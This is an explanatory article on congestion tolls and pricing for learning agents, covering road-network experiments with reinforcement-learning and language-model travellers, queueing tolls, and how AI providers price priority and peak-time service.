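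The externality update is harder to exploit in this case. If the operator ignores its influence on the toll, the toll settles at 0.43 and total delay is 0.754. An operator that looks ahead would cut its traffic on link 1 from 0.13 to 0.10, which lowers the long-run toll to 0.40. It would save only about 0.002, and total delay would rise to 0.76. Under this rule the toll falls in proportion to the load, whereas under the target rule a tiny shortfall eventually removes the whole toll.

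Changing the toll slowly does not prevent this, because a patient operator would only have to wait longer for the lower toll. Maheshwari and colleagues point out that slow changes let agents treat the toll as nearly constant, which is why their convergence proof works. But their theorems do not cover an operator that plans around the update, so a planner can't rely on them when a few companies control most of the traffic.

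### Asking agents what their time is worth

The planner could ask agents to declare their values of time, but they may lie if their answers affect what they pay. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism removes the incentive to lie by charging each agent the cost its presence imposes on the others, calculated from the others' declarations. An agent's own declaration affects which route it gets, but not the price of that route.

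Suppose a fast link takes 1 minute and has room for one agent, while a slow link takes 2 minutes. One agent values a minute at 3 and another values it at 2. The first agent gets the fast link and pays 2, the value of the minute the second agent loses as a result. If the second agent declared a value of 4, it would get the fast link but pay 3 for a minute worth 2 to it.

Jalota and colleagues prove that this works for any number of parallel links with fixed travel times and whole-number capacities, provided everyone must travel. All agents on the same link owe the same amount, so the planner can post the payments as anonymous tolls. Agents have no reason to lie, and the tolls produce the value-weighted optimum.

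In larger networks the payments may not work as tolls. Jalota and colleagues give an example in which two agents share an origin and a destination, and two of the links, A and B, can each hold only one agent. The fastest route uses both A and B, another uses only B, and the slowest uses only A. Suppose these routes take 1, 2 and 4 minutes, and the agents value a minute at 3 and 1. The best assignment sends the agent who values time more over B and the other over A.

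Each agent owes 3 under the mechanism, because the high-value agent delays the low-value one by 3 minutes worth 1 each, and the low-value agent delays the high-value one by 1 minute worth 3. But if the planner posted a toll of 3 on each route, the low-value agent would switch from its own route, which costs 4 + 3 = 7, to the route over B, which costs 2 + 3 = 5.

Tolls of 3 on A and 5 on B are the lowest that would produce the right assignment. But if the planner calculates them from declared values, the high-value agent can gain by lying. If it declared a value of 1.5 instead of 3, the tolls would fall to 1.5 and 3.5. It could then take the fastest route at a total cost of 8, compared with 11 if it told the truth. Link A would then have two agents but room for only one.

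If there are very many small agents, no single agent's declaration would change the tolls, so an agent would gain nothing by lying or by answering carefully. But an operator that declares values for thousands of agents at once could change the tolls, so it would again have a reason to understate those values.

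## What happened when tolls were tested on learned agents?

In simulations, tolls have brought the total delay of large populations of learning drivers to within about 2% of the minimum on average, even when the drivers valued time differently. Agents built on language models also respond to tolls, but less reliably. The amount they will pay to save a minute depends on which other roads are available, and their choices often fail to settle when the model itself decides how much to adjust them.

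A toll can be part of a learned agent's training reward or a price the agent sees only after training. If the toll is in the reward, the agent learns choices that suit that toll and doesn't need a concept of money. An agent that first sees a price after training has to weigh it against the delay itself. Good results with tolls in the reward are therefore weak evidence about how such an agent will respond to a price.

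### Rewarding agents for their effect on the total

A difference reward scores each agent by how much it changes the performance of the whole system. *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011) defines a version called the "wonderful life utility". It is the system's actual total performance minus the total with the agent's contribution set to zero and everything else unchanged, so it leaves out how other agents would have responded to the agent's absence.

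For congestion, the total is a delay, so each agent's penalty is the delay it adds. On a link with x users, this is

x·l(x) − (x − 1)·l(x − 1) = l(x) + (x − 1)·(l(x) − l(x − 1)).

Here l(x) is the agent's own delay, and the rest is the marginal-cost toll for indivisible agents. A difference reward therefore puts a marginal-cost toll in the training reward, counting one unit of money as one unit of delay.

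Suppose 100 agents share Pigou's two links, and link 1's delay is its number of users divided by 100. The 50th user of link 1 adds 0.99 to total delay, and a 51st would add 1.01. Each user of link 2 adds 1, so no agent has a reason to switch links when they are split evenly.

Penalising every agent by the total delay would give the same incentives as a difference reward but make learning harder. If each agent chooses link 1 with probability 0.7, an agent that moves from link 1 to link 2 lowers total delay by about 0.4. The random choices of the other 99 agents typically push the total about 1.8 above or below its average, which hides that effect, but they change the penalty under a difference reward by only about 0.09. A shared penalty would also require sending every router in a large data network the entire network's throughput at each step, as *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and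 Braess' Paradox* points out.

Early tests used Braess' paradox, in which an extra link makes everyone slower. In an example from Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment*, six vehicles each take 83 minutes, but 92 minutes at equilibrium after a connecting road opens. According to *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence*, routers with utilities designed to serve the whole network almost always avoided the paradox, even with imprecise estimates of routing costs. Shortest-path routing did far worse, even with exact costs. Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008), in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, considered learning agents on the roads and observed that a departure time is bad only in combination with the other agents' choices.

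Wang and colleagues trained a neural network with a penalty equal to the delay on a route plus its marginal-cost toll. The network assigned routes to travellers one at a time, using the current traffic on each link. In the six-vehicle example, it learned to leave the connecting road empty, which is optimal. In a larger test with 1,700 travellers, its best version came within 0.35% of the minimum total delay, compared with 4.1% above the minimum when drivers choose routes selfishly and reach equilibrium. The result depended on which routes the network could assign. Total delay was 3.49% above the minimum when it could use only the ten shortest routes for each trip, and 0.75% above when it could use fifteen.

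This experiment tested the toll as a training signal, but not as a way to steer self-interested agents. One controller chose every route, all travellers obeyed, and the calculation did not include any traveller's value of time.

When many indivisible agents learn separately, a difference reward also has the same weakness as the marginal-cost toll. The agents can remain stuck in a bad equilibrium, like the two users on their detours in the example from Paccagnan and colleagues.

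### Tolls based on current delay

Posted tolls leave route choices to the drivers, but the planner still has to calculate them. Sharon, Hanna and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time Adaptive Tolling Scheme for Optimized Social Welfare in Traffic Networks*, proposed delta-tolling, which sets each link's toll to

β·(current travel time − free travel time).

Suppose a link's travel time at flow x is l(x) = T + a·x^k, where T is its free travel time. Its marginal-cost toll is x·l'(x) = k·a·x^k, which is k times the current delay above T. Delta-tolling with β = k charges exactly this toll, and the planner doesn't need to know the link's capacity or the demand for trips. Standard road models use k = 4, so a road that takes 10 minutes when empty and 12 minutes now should have a toll equivalent to 8 minutes.

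Sharon and colleagues tested the rule on models of Sioux Falls and downtown Austin. The table gives average travel times in minutes.

| Simulation | No toll | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 | β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls, steady flows | 20.74 | 20.09 | 19.98 | 19.95 | 19.96 |
| Austin, steady flows | 21.92 | 21.81 | 21.79 | 21.78 | 21.79 |
| Sioux Falls, queues | 24.74 | 20.28 | 20.08 | 19.92 | 20.26 |
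| Austin, queues | 20.67 | 16.06 | 15.64 | 15.82 | 17.39 |

In the steady-flow simulations, all drivers valued time equally, and the tolls with β = 4 reached the computed delay optimum. Travel times could not have improved much, since without tolls they were only 4% above the optimum in Sioux Falls and less than 1% above it in Austin.

The simulations with queues gave each driver a value of time drawn from a distribution fitted to US incomes. The best tolls cut average travel time by 19% in Sioux Falls and 24% in Austin. Sharon and colleagues report these reductions as 24% and 32%, which match the time saved divided by the travel time with tolls instead of without them. The savings are larger than with steady flows because a full road blocks the roads behind it, so removing one queue can free several roads. The optimum was too hard to compute for this model, so how close the tolls came to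 it is unknown.

None of these drivers learned. At each junction in the queue simulations, a driver calculated its cheapest route from the current tolls and travel times. Drivers therefore tended to react to a toll at the same time, so the tolls had to change very slowly. The best results came when each update moved a toll only one ten-thousandth of the way towards its new value.

### Drivers that learn and value time differently

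In *Toll-Based Learning for Minimising Congestion under Heterogeneous Preferences*, Ramos, Rădulescu and colleagues (2020) used drivers that estimate the cost of each of their routes, including the toll, through Q-learning. Each driver usually takes the route with the lowest estimated cost and sometimes tries another.

A driver's cost is (1 − η)·delay + η·toll, where η is the weight it gives to money, so its value of time is (1 − η)/η. The driver reports η, and its toll on a link is

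l(x) + x·l'(x)/η.

The η terms in the driver's cost cancel, leaving l(x) + x·l'(x) whatever the driver's value of time. Every driver then behaves like one who values delay at 1 and pays the marginal-cost toll.

On Pigou's links at the even split, a driver with a value of time of 2 is charged 2 on link 1 and 1 on link 2. A driver with a value of time of 0.5 is charged 1.25 and 1. Route choice depends only on the difference between the links, which is 1 for the high-value driver and 0.25 for the low-value one. Each difference is the toll that would suit a population made up entirely of that type of driver. But link 2 now has a toll of 1 even though its users delay nobody, so Ramos and colleagues also consider returning much of the revenue.

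The experiments ran for 10,000 rounds on synthetic and real road networks with 1,700 to 360,600 drivers. The table shows total delay divided by the optimum when η was spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there were no refunds. The average covers more networks than the three listed.

| Network | Personal tolls | Marginal-cost tolls that ignore preferences | Delta-tolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortúzar–Willumsen (1,700 drivers) | 1.000 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
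| Sioux Falls | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.010 |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 1.015 | 1.023 | 1.023 |
| Average | 1.002 | 1.020 | 1.020 |

Without tolls, the equilibrium is about 4% above the optimum in both the Ortúzar–Willumsen network, which Wang and colleagues also used, and Sharon and colleagues' steady-flow model of Sioux Falls. Tolls that ignored preferences therefore achieved most of the possible improvement there. When η varied little between drivers, all three methods came within 0.4% of the optimum on average. These figures are somewhat favourable because Ramos and colleagues reported results for the best learning-rule settings they found.

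Personal tolls did better here because they used information about each driver. Neither alternative took the drivers' valuations into account, so the comparison doesn't show that tolls need to be personal. In the steady-flow model, one fixed toll per link can also reach the optimum if the planner knows those valuations. It would even lead to lower value-weighted delay, because personal tolls that make everyone behave alike give high-value drivers no particular reason to take the faster links.

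Drivers can lower their tolls by exaggerating how much they care about money. When some did this in the simulations, total delay rose from 0.5% to 0.9% above the optimum. Ramos and colleagues added a check every 100 rounds to penalise drivers who too often chose a route that would not be best for someone with their reported preference. This brought the excess delay back to 0.5%.

A more careful liar could escape the check by behaving exactly like the type it claims to be. On Pigou's links, suppose a driver with a value of time of 2 reports 0.5. Its toll on link 1 falls from 2 to 1.25. Both links cost the same for the type it reports, so it can take link 1 every day and still pass the check. Its true cost, by Ramos and colleagues' measure, falls from 1 to 0.75.

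These drivers also learn about tolls only by paying them. Their learning rate shrinks after each round, by between 0.01% and 2% in the settings tested, so that their choices settle. At 2%, the rate falls below one millionth of its starting value after about 700 rounds. Changing a toll after that would have almost no effect on the drivers' estimates, so the planner would have to restart the learning or use agents that can read the new price.

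### One toll rule for all drivers

*Scaling Marginal Cost Tolling to Address Heterogeneity under Imperfect Information* (Rosseau, Turrini and colleagues, 2025) replaces each driver's η in this formula with a single number, μ. Everyone on a link then pays the same toll, l(x) + x·l'(x)/μ, and the planner doesn't ask for anyone's preferences.

With μ = 0.5, the toll charges for each link's own delay as well as for the congestion a driver causes. On Pigou's links, total delay is then 0.76 whether 70% or 30% of the drivers have a value of time of 2 and the rest 0.5. The optimum is 0.75, and a toll equal to the load gives 0.78. Charging for delay improves the result because it gives all drivers the same extra reason to avoid delay, so they differ less in how they choose.

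Rosseau and colleagues tested the rule on Pigou's links, on six networks with Braess' paradox and on the Sioux Falls network. They drew preferences from several distributions, including, for Sioux Falls, one based on US incomes. In the Braess networks, tolls with μ = 2.5 reduced total delay from about 33% above the optimum to at most 12% above it. They describe the tolls at this setting as small, but raising μ shrinks only the congestion part of the toll, not the part equal to the link's own delay.

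A standard algorithm computed the equilibrium for each μ, so the simulated drivers did not learn. Rosseau and colleagues suggest that the planner could learn, by starting with a large μ and using Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on the results so far. Trials matter because too small a μ can push traffic from a good road to a much slower one.

### Benchmarks and other shared resources

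If an agent receives delay and tolls as one combined cost, researchers cannot see how it would trade one for the other. *MOMALAND* (Felten, Ucak and colleagues, 2024) includes a route-choice benchmark that reports travel time and money to each learning driver separately, so researchers can give drivers different values of time without changing the roads. Both costs rise as more drivers take the same route. The networks include Braess' paradox and some modelled on real cities.

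The same collection includes a test outside traffic, in which tourists choose between sections of a beach. Their enjoyment depends on how crowded their section is and on the mix of people there. Researchers can give each agent either its own section's reward or the total for the whole beach, which lets them compare selfish training with training on the common good. A tax on crowded sections would add a third case, in which agents keep their own objectives but pay for the crowding they cause. Rosseau and colleagues propose extending their toll rule to similar problems, such as common-pool resources, which users can deplete by taking too much.

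Averages over all drivers can hide differences in how quickly they adapt. In *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents*, Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos (2026) found that expanding a simulated transport network could raise both efficiency and inequality, because faster learners used the new routes before others adapted. A change in tolls could have a similar effect, even if all drivers valued time equally.

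### Language-model travellers on a toll road

A language model can take a toll into account even if it has never paid it before. In an experiment in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, DeepSeek-V3.1 represented a group of travellers who each earned HK$25,000 a month. They could take a free road or pay HK$30 for a faster one. Without traffic, the free road took 45 minutes and the toll road took 30, and both slowed down as traffic increased.

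Each simulated day, the model received the travel times and tolls and chose which roads to use more. A fixed rule then shifted some traffic to those roads, in smaller steps as the days passed. The model's weights never changed, so learning came only from the record of earlier days in its prompt and from the rule.

Traffic settled within 10 to 20 days, with 69% on the toll road. Total delay was only 0.2% above the minimum, which would have occurred with 73% on the toll road. That optimum is calculated from the roads' delay functions, as the experiment did not include one. If the travellers had cared only about time, all of them would have taken the faster road, and total delay would have been 13% above the minimum. The HK$30 toll therefore came close to minimizing total delay for these travellers, although it was not chosen for that purpose.

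The experiment then added a third road that had a HK$34 toll and took 37 minutes when empty. It was slower and more expensive than the HK$30 road, and almost nobody used it. The share on the HK$30 road still rose from 69% to 74%, although in the standard model an unused road makes no difference to the others. In another version, where the free road took only 40 minutes when empty, the share on the HK$30 road rose from 55% to 66%.

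The table also gives the value of time that these shares imply. When travellers use both the free road and the HK$30 road, the time they save on the toll road should be worth about HK$30 to them. In the first row they save 12.7 minutes, so a minute is worth about HK$2.4.

| Free road when empty | Third road | Share on HK$30 road | Implied value of a minute | Total delay above optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
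| 45 minutes | No | 69% | HK$2.4 | 0.2% |
| 45 minutes | Yes | 74% | HK$2.6 | 7% |
| 40 minutes | No | 55% | HK$3.1 | 1% |
| 40 minutes | Yes | 66% | HK$3.7 | 3% |

The third road makes a lower total delay possible, but its high toll keeps people off it. The tolls, not the travellers, therefore cause the larger gaps in the second and fourth rows.

The travellers' responses imply a value of time that ranges from HK$2.4 to HK$3.7 a minute, although the salary and the HK$30 toll are the same in every row. This is a problem because, for identical agents on two roads, the right toll is proportional to their value of time. If a planner set the toll using the HK$3.1 measured without the third road, then opened that road and travellers acted as if a minute were worth HK$3.7, the toll would be about 16% too low.

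Human shoppers show a similar pattern, called the decoy effect, in which an inferior option makes a better one look more attractive. The prompt told the language model to reason like a person with limited rationality, which may have caused part of the effect. A model told to minimise a stated cost might not show it. The effect also matters less when the extra road is a real alternative. In a version where the HK$30 road had half the capacity, the language model split traffic almost evenly between the two toll roads, close to what the standard model predicted.

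### Does the value of time survive a change of prompt or model?

In another experiment in the same paper, the model simulated commuters earning $2,000, $7,000 or $12,000 a month, who chose between public transport, driving, and parking outside the city to take the metro. About 52% of the richest group and almost none of the poorest chose to drive, so the model's choices did vary with income.

The model's response to price is less convincing. About 44% of the poorest group chose to park and take the metro, although parking alone cost $25 a day and a return trip by public transport cost $16. Over 20 working days, parking would cost $500, a quarter of their salary. The model's instructions included no formula for the value of time, so describing a commuter as poor did not necessarily make the model choose as a poor commuter would.

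The final shares varied less between runs when the prompt described each group's housing and cars as well as its income. In these runs, the model answered each question ten times and the majority answer counted. A single answer from a briefly described agent is therefore a poor measure of its value of time.

Other research supports this. According to the review in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the value language models place on travel time depends on income, trip purpose and the trade-off between time and cost. But the models did not fully match human behaviour and represented differences between groups only to a limited extent.

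There is less evidence on whether the results hold across models. The experiments on crowded public transport showed the same broad patterns when repeated with another model, Qwen-3.8-Max. That check did not cover the toll roads, so it doesn't show whether two models would put the same price on a minute.

### Competing for places on a bus

The public transport experiments had no congestion toll, but they show how the attitude to risk in a model can change the toll required. Fifty travellers chose between a subway trip that always took 45 minutes and a trip by shuttle and minibus. The minibus had 25 places, and anyone who missed it had to wait for the next one.

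In one version, the minibus trip took 40 minutes for people who got a place and 54 for those who chose it but didn't get one. Total delay was smallest when 25 people chose the minibus. Travellers who cared only about their average time would keep switching to it until about 39 people chose it. Its average time would then be 45 minutes, no faster than the alternative, and total delay would be 6% above the optimum.

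The model sent 31 people to the minibus, putting total delay 2.5% above the optimum. In three similar versions it sent 26 or 27, putting total delay less than 1% above the optimum. Its tendency to avoid the risk of a long wait therefore partly replaced a toll by keeping some people off the minibus. A planner who assumed that these agents cared only about average delay would set the minibus toll too high and leave places empty.

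This caution depended on what happened to travellers who missed the minibus. When they would still arrive no later than by subway, the share choosing the minibus rose to 91%. This did not increase total delay, because the travellers who had to wait took 45 minutes, the same as by subway.

### Do copies of the same model crowd together?

Copies of one model may all respond to a low price in the same way, which could raise everyone's costs. In a game that Goodyear and colleagues gave to language-model agents, 18 agents choose between two routes for 40 rounds. Each route costs an agent 210 plus 10 for every agent on it, so an even split costs each agent 300, while putting everyone on one route would cost each agent 390.

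The agents could avoid most of that loss without coordinating. If each tossed a coin, the average cost would be 305. The even split is both the equilibrium and the optimum, so this game needs no toll. The game also can't show how much the agents value time, because the prompt combines time, tolls and fuel into a single travel cost.

Crowding did appear when a language model controlled the size of its own adjustments. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* compares ways of updating route choices on three road networks without tolls. When the model directly set the new share for each route, traffic was still swinging strongly after 50 days in all but one case. The shares also kept swinging on the toll road when the model set them directly.

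When the model only chose which routes to use more and a rule with shrinking steps set how much traffic to move, traffic came close to equilibrium after about ten days. The model's own choices sometimes helped, as when it did not send more traffic to an already popular route or ignored a very small difference in travel time. But nothing made it reduce its adjustments consistently over time.

In these experiments, one model decided for everyone making the same trip, so the results show what happens when copies of an agent agree perfectly. Agents that decide separately can do better or worse. The paper's literature review cites a 20-day experiment by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which language-model travellers reached equal travel times on two routes. It also cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2024) in which travellers kept switching between two identical routes.

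Language models have trouble randomising even in rock–paper–scissors, where they may favour some moves over others. Instead, the model can choose only the probabilities and leave an ordinary program to draw the route. If the program draws separately for each copy, identical agents can spread out without communicating, even if every copy chooses the same probabilities.

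## How would a toll work in a shared AI service?

Requests to an AI model arrive at irregular times, so they can queue even when the model has capacity to spare. Waits grow very quickly as the model fills up, so a toll would have to rise just as quickly. If some requests are more urgent than others, the provider also needs more than one price so that urgent requests can go first. AI companies already sell the same model at several speeds, but most of their prices stay the same however busy the model is, and at the busiest times they rely on limits instead. An agent's budget may also be a poor guide to what its task is worth, so prices could put less valuable requests first.

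### One server and random arrivals

Suppose a server can handle an average of 10 jobs a second and an average of 8 arrive each second. The jobs arrive at random and vary in length, with both the gaps between arrivals and the lengths following exponential distributions (an M/M/1 queue). The server is idle a fifth of the time, but a queue still forms when several jobs arrive close together or one takes unusually long. In a Vickrey queue, nobody would wait at this load.

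If x jobs arrive each second, a job spends an average of 1/(10 − x) seconds in the system, including its own processing. At 8 jobs a second this is 0.5 seconds. The formula works like the delay function of a road link, so the marginal-cost rule x·l'(x) gives

x/(10 − x)² = 8/4 = 2.

For small increases in traffic, each extra job therefore adds a total of 2 seconds of delay to the others, four times the delay it suffers itself. The toll per job is 2 seconds times the average cost of a second of delay to the jobs on the server, or 2 cents if that average is one cent. The same calculation gives 0.2 seconds of added delay per job at 5 jobs a second, and 9 seconds at 9 jobs a second.

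A toll of 2 is right only if 8 jobs a second is the right load. Suppose agents can also use a second model that always takes 0.5 seconds, and everyone values a second of delay at 1. Without a toll, all 8 jobs a second can end up on the server, where each also takes 0.5 seconds. Total delay is smallest when the server handles about 5.5 jobs a second and each takes 0.22 seconds. A toll of 0.28 produces this split and cuts total delay by 38%. A planner who measured the harm at the untolled load and charged 2 would drive everyone off the server.

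### Should a job join the queue at all?

Agents in this example know only the average delay. Naor studied agents who can see the queue before they decide in *The Regulation of Queue Size by Levying Tolls* (1969). He wanted to show that Martin Beckmann's argument for road tolls also works for queues.

In Naor's model a finished job earns a reward R, and each second in the system costs C. With a server that handles μ jobs a second, an agent that finds i jobs already there expects its own to take (i + 1)/μ seconds. It therefore joins if

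R ≥ (i + 1)·C/μ,

and otherwise gives up. If R and C are both 1 and the server handles 10 jobs a second, agents join until 10 jobs are present. The arrival rate doesn't appear in this rule, which made Naor doubt that the rule could be best for everyone. A job that joins a long queue does more harm when many others are about to arrive behind it.

The best limit follows from the queue's long-run behaviour. If agents stop joining once n jobs are present, the chance of finding i jobs is proportional to 0.8^i for i up to n, where 0.8 is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. These probabilities give the number of jobs finished per second and the average number in the system, which together determine the net gain, defined as the rewards minus the cost of the time spent. The table compares three tolls on the example server.

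| Toll per job | Most jobs present | Share of agents that give up | Jobs finished per second | Net gain per second, toll revenue included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2% | 7.8 | 4.85 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 12% | 7.0 | 5.46 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 26% | 5.9 | 5.05 |

The best limit is 4 jobs, and any toll above 0.5 and up to 0.6 produces it. The toll raises the total gain by 13%, but at 0.6 it also collects 4.22 per second from the agents, so they are much worse off unless they get the money back.

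A server owner who keeps the revenue would charge 0.8. Naor proves that the owner's toll is never lower than the best one in this model and is often too high. Hilderbrand and Edelson (1975), in *Congestion Tolls for Poisson Queuing Processes*, found that the two tolls are the same for customers with the same value of time if the owner can charge a two-part tariff, such as a subscription plus a price per job. The owner can then collect the whole gain through the subscription, so it sets the toll that makes the gain largest. When values of time differ, the owner's toll can be too high, too low or exactly right. It can be too low because the owner considers delay only to the extent that it drives away marginal customers, who may be more patient than the rest.

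Instead of charging a toll, the planner could refuse new jobs whenever 4 are present. Naor remarks that this rule would need careful explaining, since it turns away customers who are willing to wait.

Another way is to run the newest job first and let it interrupt the others. A job at the back of the queue then delays nobody by staying, so its agent gives up exactly when it should. However, an agent can cancel an old job and resubmit it as a new one, which is very easy for software. Haviv and Oz (2015) review mechanisms of both kinds in *Regulating an observable M/M/1 queue* and suggest new ones without payments.

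### Prices for urgent and patient jobs

A single toll can control how many jobs enter, but not which jobs go first. In *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, Mendelson and Whang (1990) model users who differ in their delay costs, average job lengths and demand. They derive a price for each priority class that leads users to send the right number of jobs and choose the right class. The provider doesn't have to know how much delay costs any particular user.

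Suppose half of the 8 jobs a second lose 2 for each second of delay and the other half lose 0.5. The server always finishes the job it is running and then takes a priority job if one is waiting. A new arrival has to wait an average of 0.08 seconds for the job in progress. Priority jobs also wait for other priority jobs, which take up 40% of the server's time, and ordinary jobs wait for everything:

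- priority: 0.08/(1 − 0.4) = 0.13 seconds
- ordinary: 0.08/((1 − 0.4)·(1 − 0.8)) = 0.67 seconds

In first-in, first-out order, every job would wait 0.4 seconds. Letting urgent jobs go first leaves the average wait unchanged, so it would not help a planner who counts every second equally. But it cuts the total cost of delay from 5 to 3.4 per second.

The right price for each class is the cost that one more job in it imposes on all the others, which is 1.37 for priority and 0.97 for ordinary service. Paying the extra 0.40 for priority shortens the wait by 0.53 seconds, which is worth 1.07 to an urgent agent and 0.27 to a patient one. Only the urgent agent will pay it, so nobody has to check what the agents say about their work. If priority were free, both would claim it and the queue would be first-in, first-out again.

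Even with the right premium, all the agents can end up paying for priority without anyone being served sooner. Suppose every job must run and everyone is paying for priority. A patient agent that stopped paying would go behind all the others and wait 1.6 seconds longer. It would save the 0.40 premium but lose 0.80 from the delay, so it keeps paying.

A premium above 0.80 would rule this out, but then nobody would be the first to buy priority. When nobody else has it, priority saves only 0.32 seconds, which is worth 0.64 to an urgent agent. No fixed premium excludes both outcomes, but the provider could do so by charging 1 for each second that priority actually saves. Urgent agents would then always buy priority and patient ones never would, whatever the others did.

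### Do long jobs owe more per second?

Language models bill by the token, a word or part of a word, so a job ten times as long costs about ten times as much. Whether its toll should also be ten times as large depends on how the server schedules work. On the example server in first-in, first-out order, a job that runs for t seconds delays the others by a total of

16t + 20t²

seconds. The first term comes from jobs that arrive while it is waiting and the second from jobs that arrive while it is running, including the knock-on delays to those behind them. A job of 0.1 seconds causes 1.8 seconds of delay, and a job of 1 second causes 36, twenty times as much.

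Servers for language models usually run many requests side by side. If the requests share the capacity equally, short jobs don't have to wait for long ones to finish. The delay a job causes is then 20t, exactly proportional to its length, so a toll per token is suitable. *Optimal incentive-compatible pricing for M/G/1 queues* (2003) extends Mendelson and Whang's results to job lengths that follow any distribution, for servers that finish each job before starting the next.

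### What providers charge for speed

Most large providers now sell the same model at several speeds. The table gives the price of a million output tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

| Service | What the customer gets | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Results within about 24 hours | $20 |
| Eight-hour window | Results in the background within eight hours | $24 |
| Two-hour window | Results in the background within two hours | $28 |
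| Standard | An answer at normal speed | $40 |
| Fast | Up to 2.5 times the normal speed | $80 |
| Ultrafast | Less time between tokens than Fast | $120, rising to $240 in March 2027 |

A menu like this implies how much a user must value time for each step up in speed to be worth buying. Suppose standard service produces 50 tokens a second. A 1,000-token answer then takes 20 seconds and costs 4 cents, not counting the charge for input. With fast service at its full 2.5 times the speed, the same answer takes 8 seconds and costs 8 cents. Fast service is therefore worth buying if saving 12 seconds is worth more than 4 cents, or $12 an hour. It will often be worth that to a person waiting for the answer, but not for a job running overnight.

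The eight-hour window saves 1.6 cents on the same answer, or 0.2 cents per hour of delay if the job takes the full eight hours. But a task that needs 10,000 such answers saves $160, or $20 per hour, because the delay affects the task only once. An agent that weighed each call separately would make the wrong choice for the task.

OpenAI also offers Flex, which charges batch prices for requests that can wait. When capacity is short, OpenAI may refuse a Flex request without charging for it. OpenAI is winding Flex down, and the newer windows let it hold a job until there is room instead of refusing it. Under Batch, OpenAI cancels unfinished work when the time runs out and charges only for completed work, according to its *Batch API FAQ*.

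Google's *Priority inference* lists a similar range for Gemini. Priority costs 75% to 100% more than Standard, and other traffic never displaces a Priority request. Flex and Batch cost half as much as Standard. Flex aims to answer within 1 to 15 minutes, and Google's *Flex inference* explains that it runs on off-peak capacity that Google can withdraw. According to Mistral's *Priority Tier*, Mistral queues Priority requests ahead of standard ones when load is high.

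Google and Mistral sell a place in a queue, as in Mendelson and Whang's model. Anthropic's *Fast mode* describes a different product, the same model in a faster configuration. This configuration writes at up to 2.5 times the usual speed but does little to shorten the wait for the first token, so customers aren't mainly paying to jump a queue. Part of the premium may pay for extra hardware. Anthropic also used to sell priority to organisations that reserved capacity in advance, but its *Service tiers* lists that tier as closed to new customers.

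### Peak prices and peak limits

DeepSeek's price list is the closest thing to a time-varying toll. In DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*, every rate is twice as high from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. These hours cover the working day in China, where the company is based, except for a cheaper period around lunch. A million output tokens from V4-Pro cost $3.96 at the peak and $1.98 otherwise. When DeepSeek (2026) announced the scheme in August, it presented the lower rates as a way to schedule work more flexibly. The scheme also raised prices sharply, and Fortune's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026) reported that the new peak rates were more than four times the old ones.

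The price halves at 10:00 UTC, which makes it a step toll. Agents that can wait have a strong incentive to hold their requests until then, just as drivers brake before a toll drops, and software can time this to the second. A price that fell a little every few minutes would spread the requests out.

Subscribers who pay a fixed monthly fee have no price per request, so a provider has to steer them through their usage allowances instead. For two weeks in March 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits of most Claude subscribers outside the weekday peak, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Anthropic then made the five-hour allowance run out faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, while weekly limits stayed the same. An Anthropic employee estimated that about 7% of users would hit limits they had not hit before.

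Deducting more from a user's allowance for peak-hour use is a form of toll. It affects people who are close to their limit, but someone who never reaches it can use the model at the busiest hour without penalty. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* later announced the end of the peak-hour reduction in usage limits for the coding tool Claude Code on two individual plans, and a deal for a large amount of new computing capacity. Adding capacity is an alternative to raising the toll as a way to shorten the queue.

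### How these prices differ from tolls

A congestion toll rises and falls with the load. On the example server, one extra job does 45 times as much harm at 9 jobs a second as at 5. OpenAI's Fast service costs twice the standard rate at any hour, and even DeepSeek's peak rates depend on the time of day, not the number of requests. A fixed premium will be too low at some times or too high at others.

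When demand exceeds what the providers can handle, they mostly change the service rather than the price. Google moves excess Priority requests to Standard and bills them at the standard rate. OpenAI's *Fast mode* describes a similar rule for customers whose traffic grows too quickly. These rules protect customers from paying for speed they don't get, which partly ties what they pay to the time saved. But the most urgent requests can lose their priority when it is worth most, however much the customer would pay to keep it.

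The sellers also have a different aim from the planner in the theory. *Priority Pricing in Queues with a Continuous Distribution of Customer Valuations* (2016) derives the priority prices that maximize a provider's revenue when the provider can't observe what each customer would pay. With fixed volumes, an owner of the example server could raise the premium from 0.40 to almost 1.07 and still sell priority to the same agents. The jobs would run in the same order, but the owner would keep most of the gain.

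When the volume of requests can change, high prices also keep useful work away, as Naor's revenue-maximising toll does. Providers publish their prices but not how much one customer's requests delay another's, so outsiders can't tell how much of a premium reflects congestion. Agents respond to the whole price, including any part unrelated to congestion, and the price differences between their options steer them.

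### Do the network theorems cover agent workloads?

An agent may call the same model dozens of times to plan a task, write code and correct its mistakes. In principle, tolls can handle these repeated calls when flows are steady, because the linear programme behind the tolls requires only that loads grow in proportion to the number of tasks. A task with four calls adds four to the model's load, takes 2 seconds on the example server (0.5 seconds per call) and owes four tolls.

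An agent often chooses how many calls to make, though, since it can check its work once more or stop early. Calls are then like optional trips, and a single toll may not suit everyone if the planner counts every second of delay equally. A toll could also lead agents to skip checks that were worth making, and a planner who measured only delay would miss that loss.

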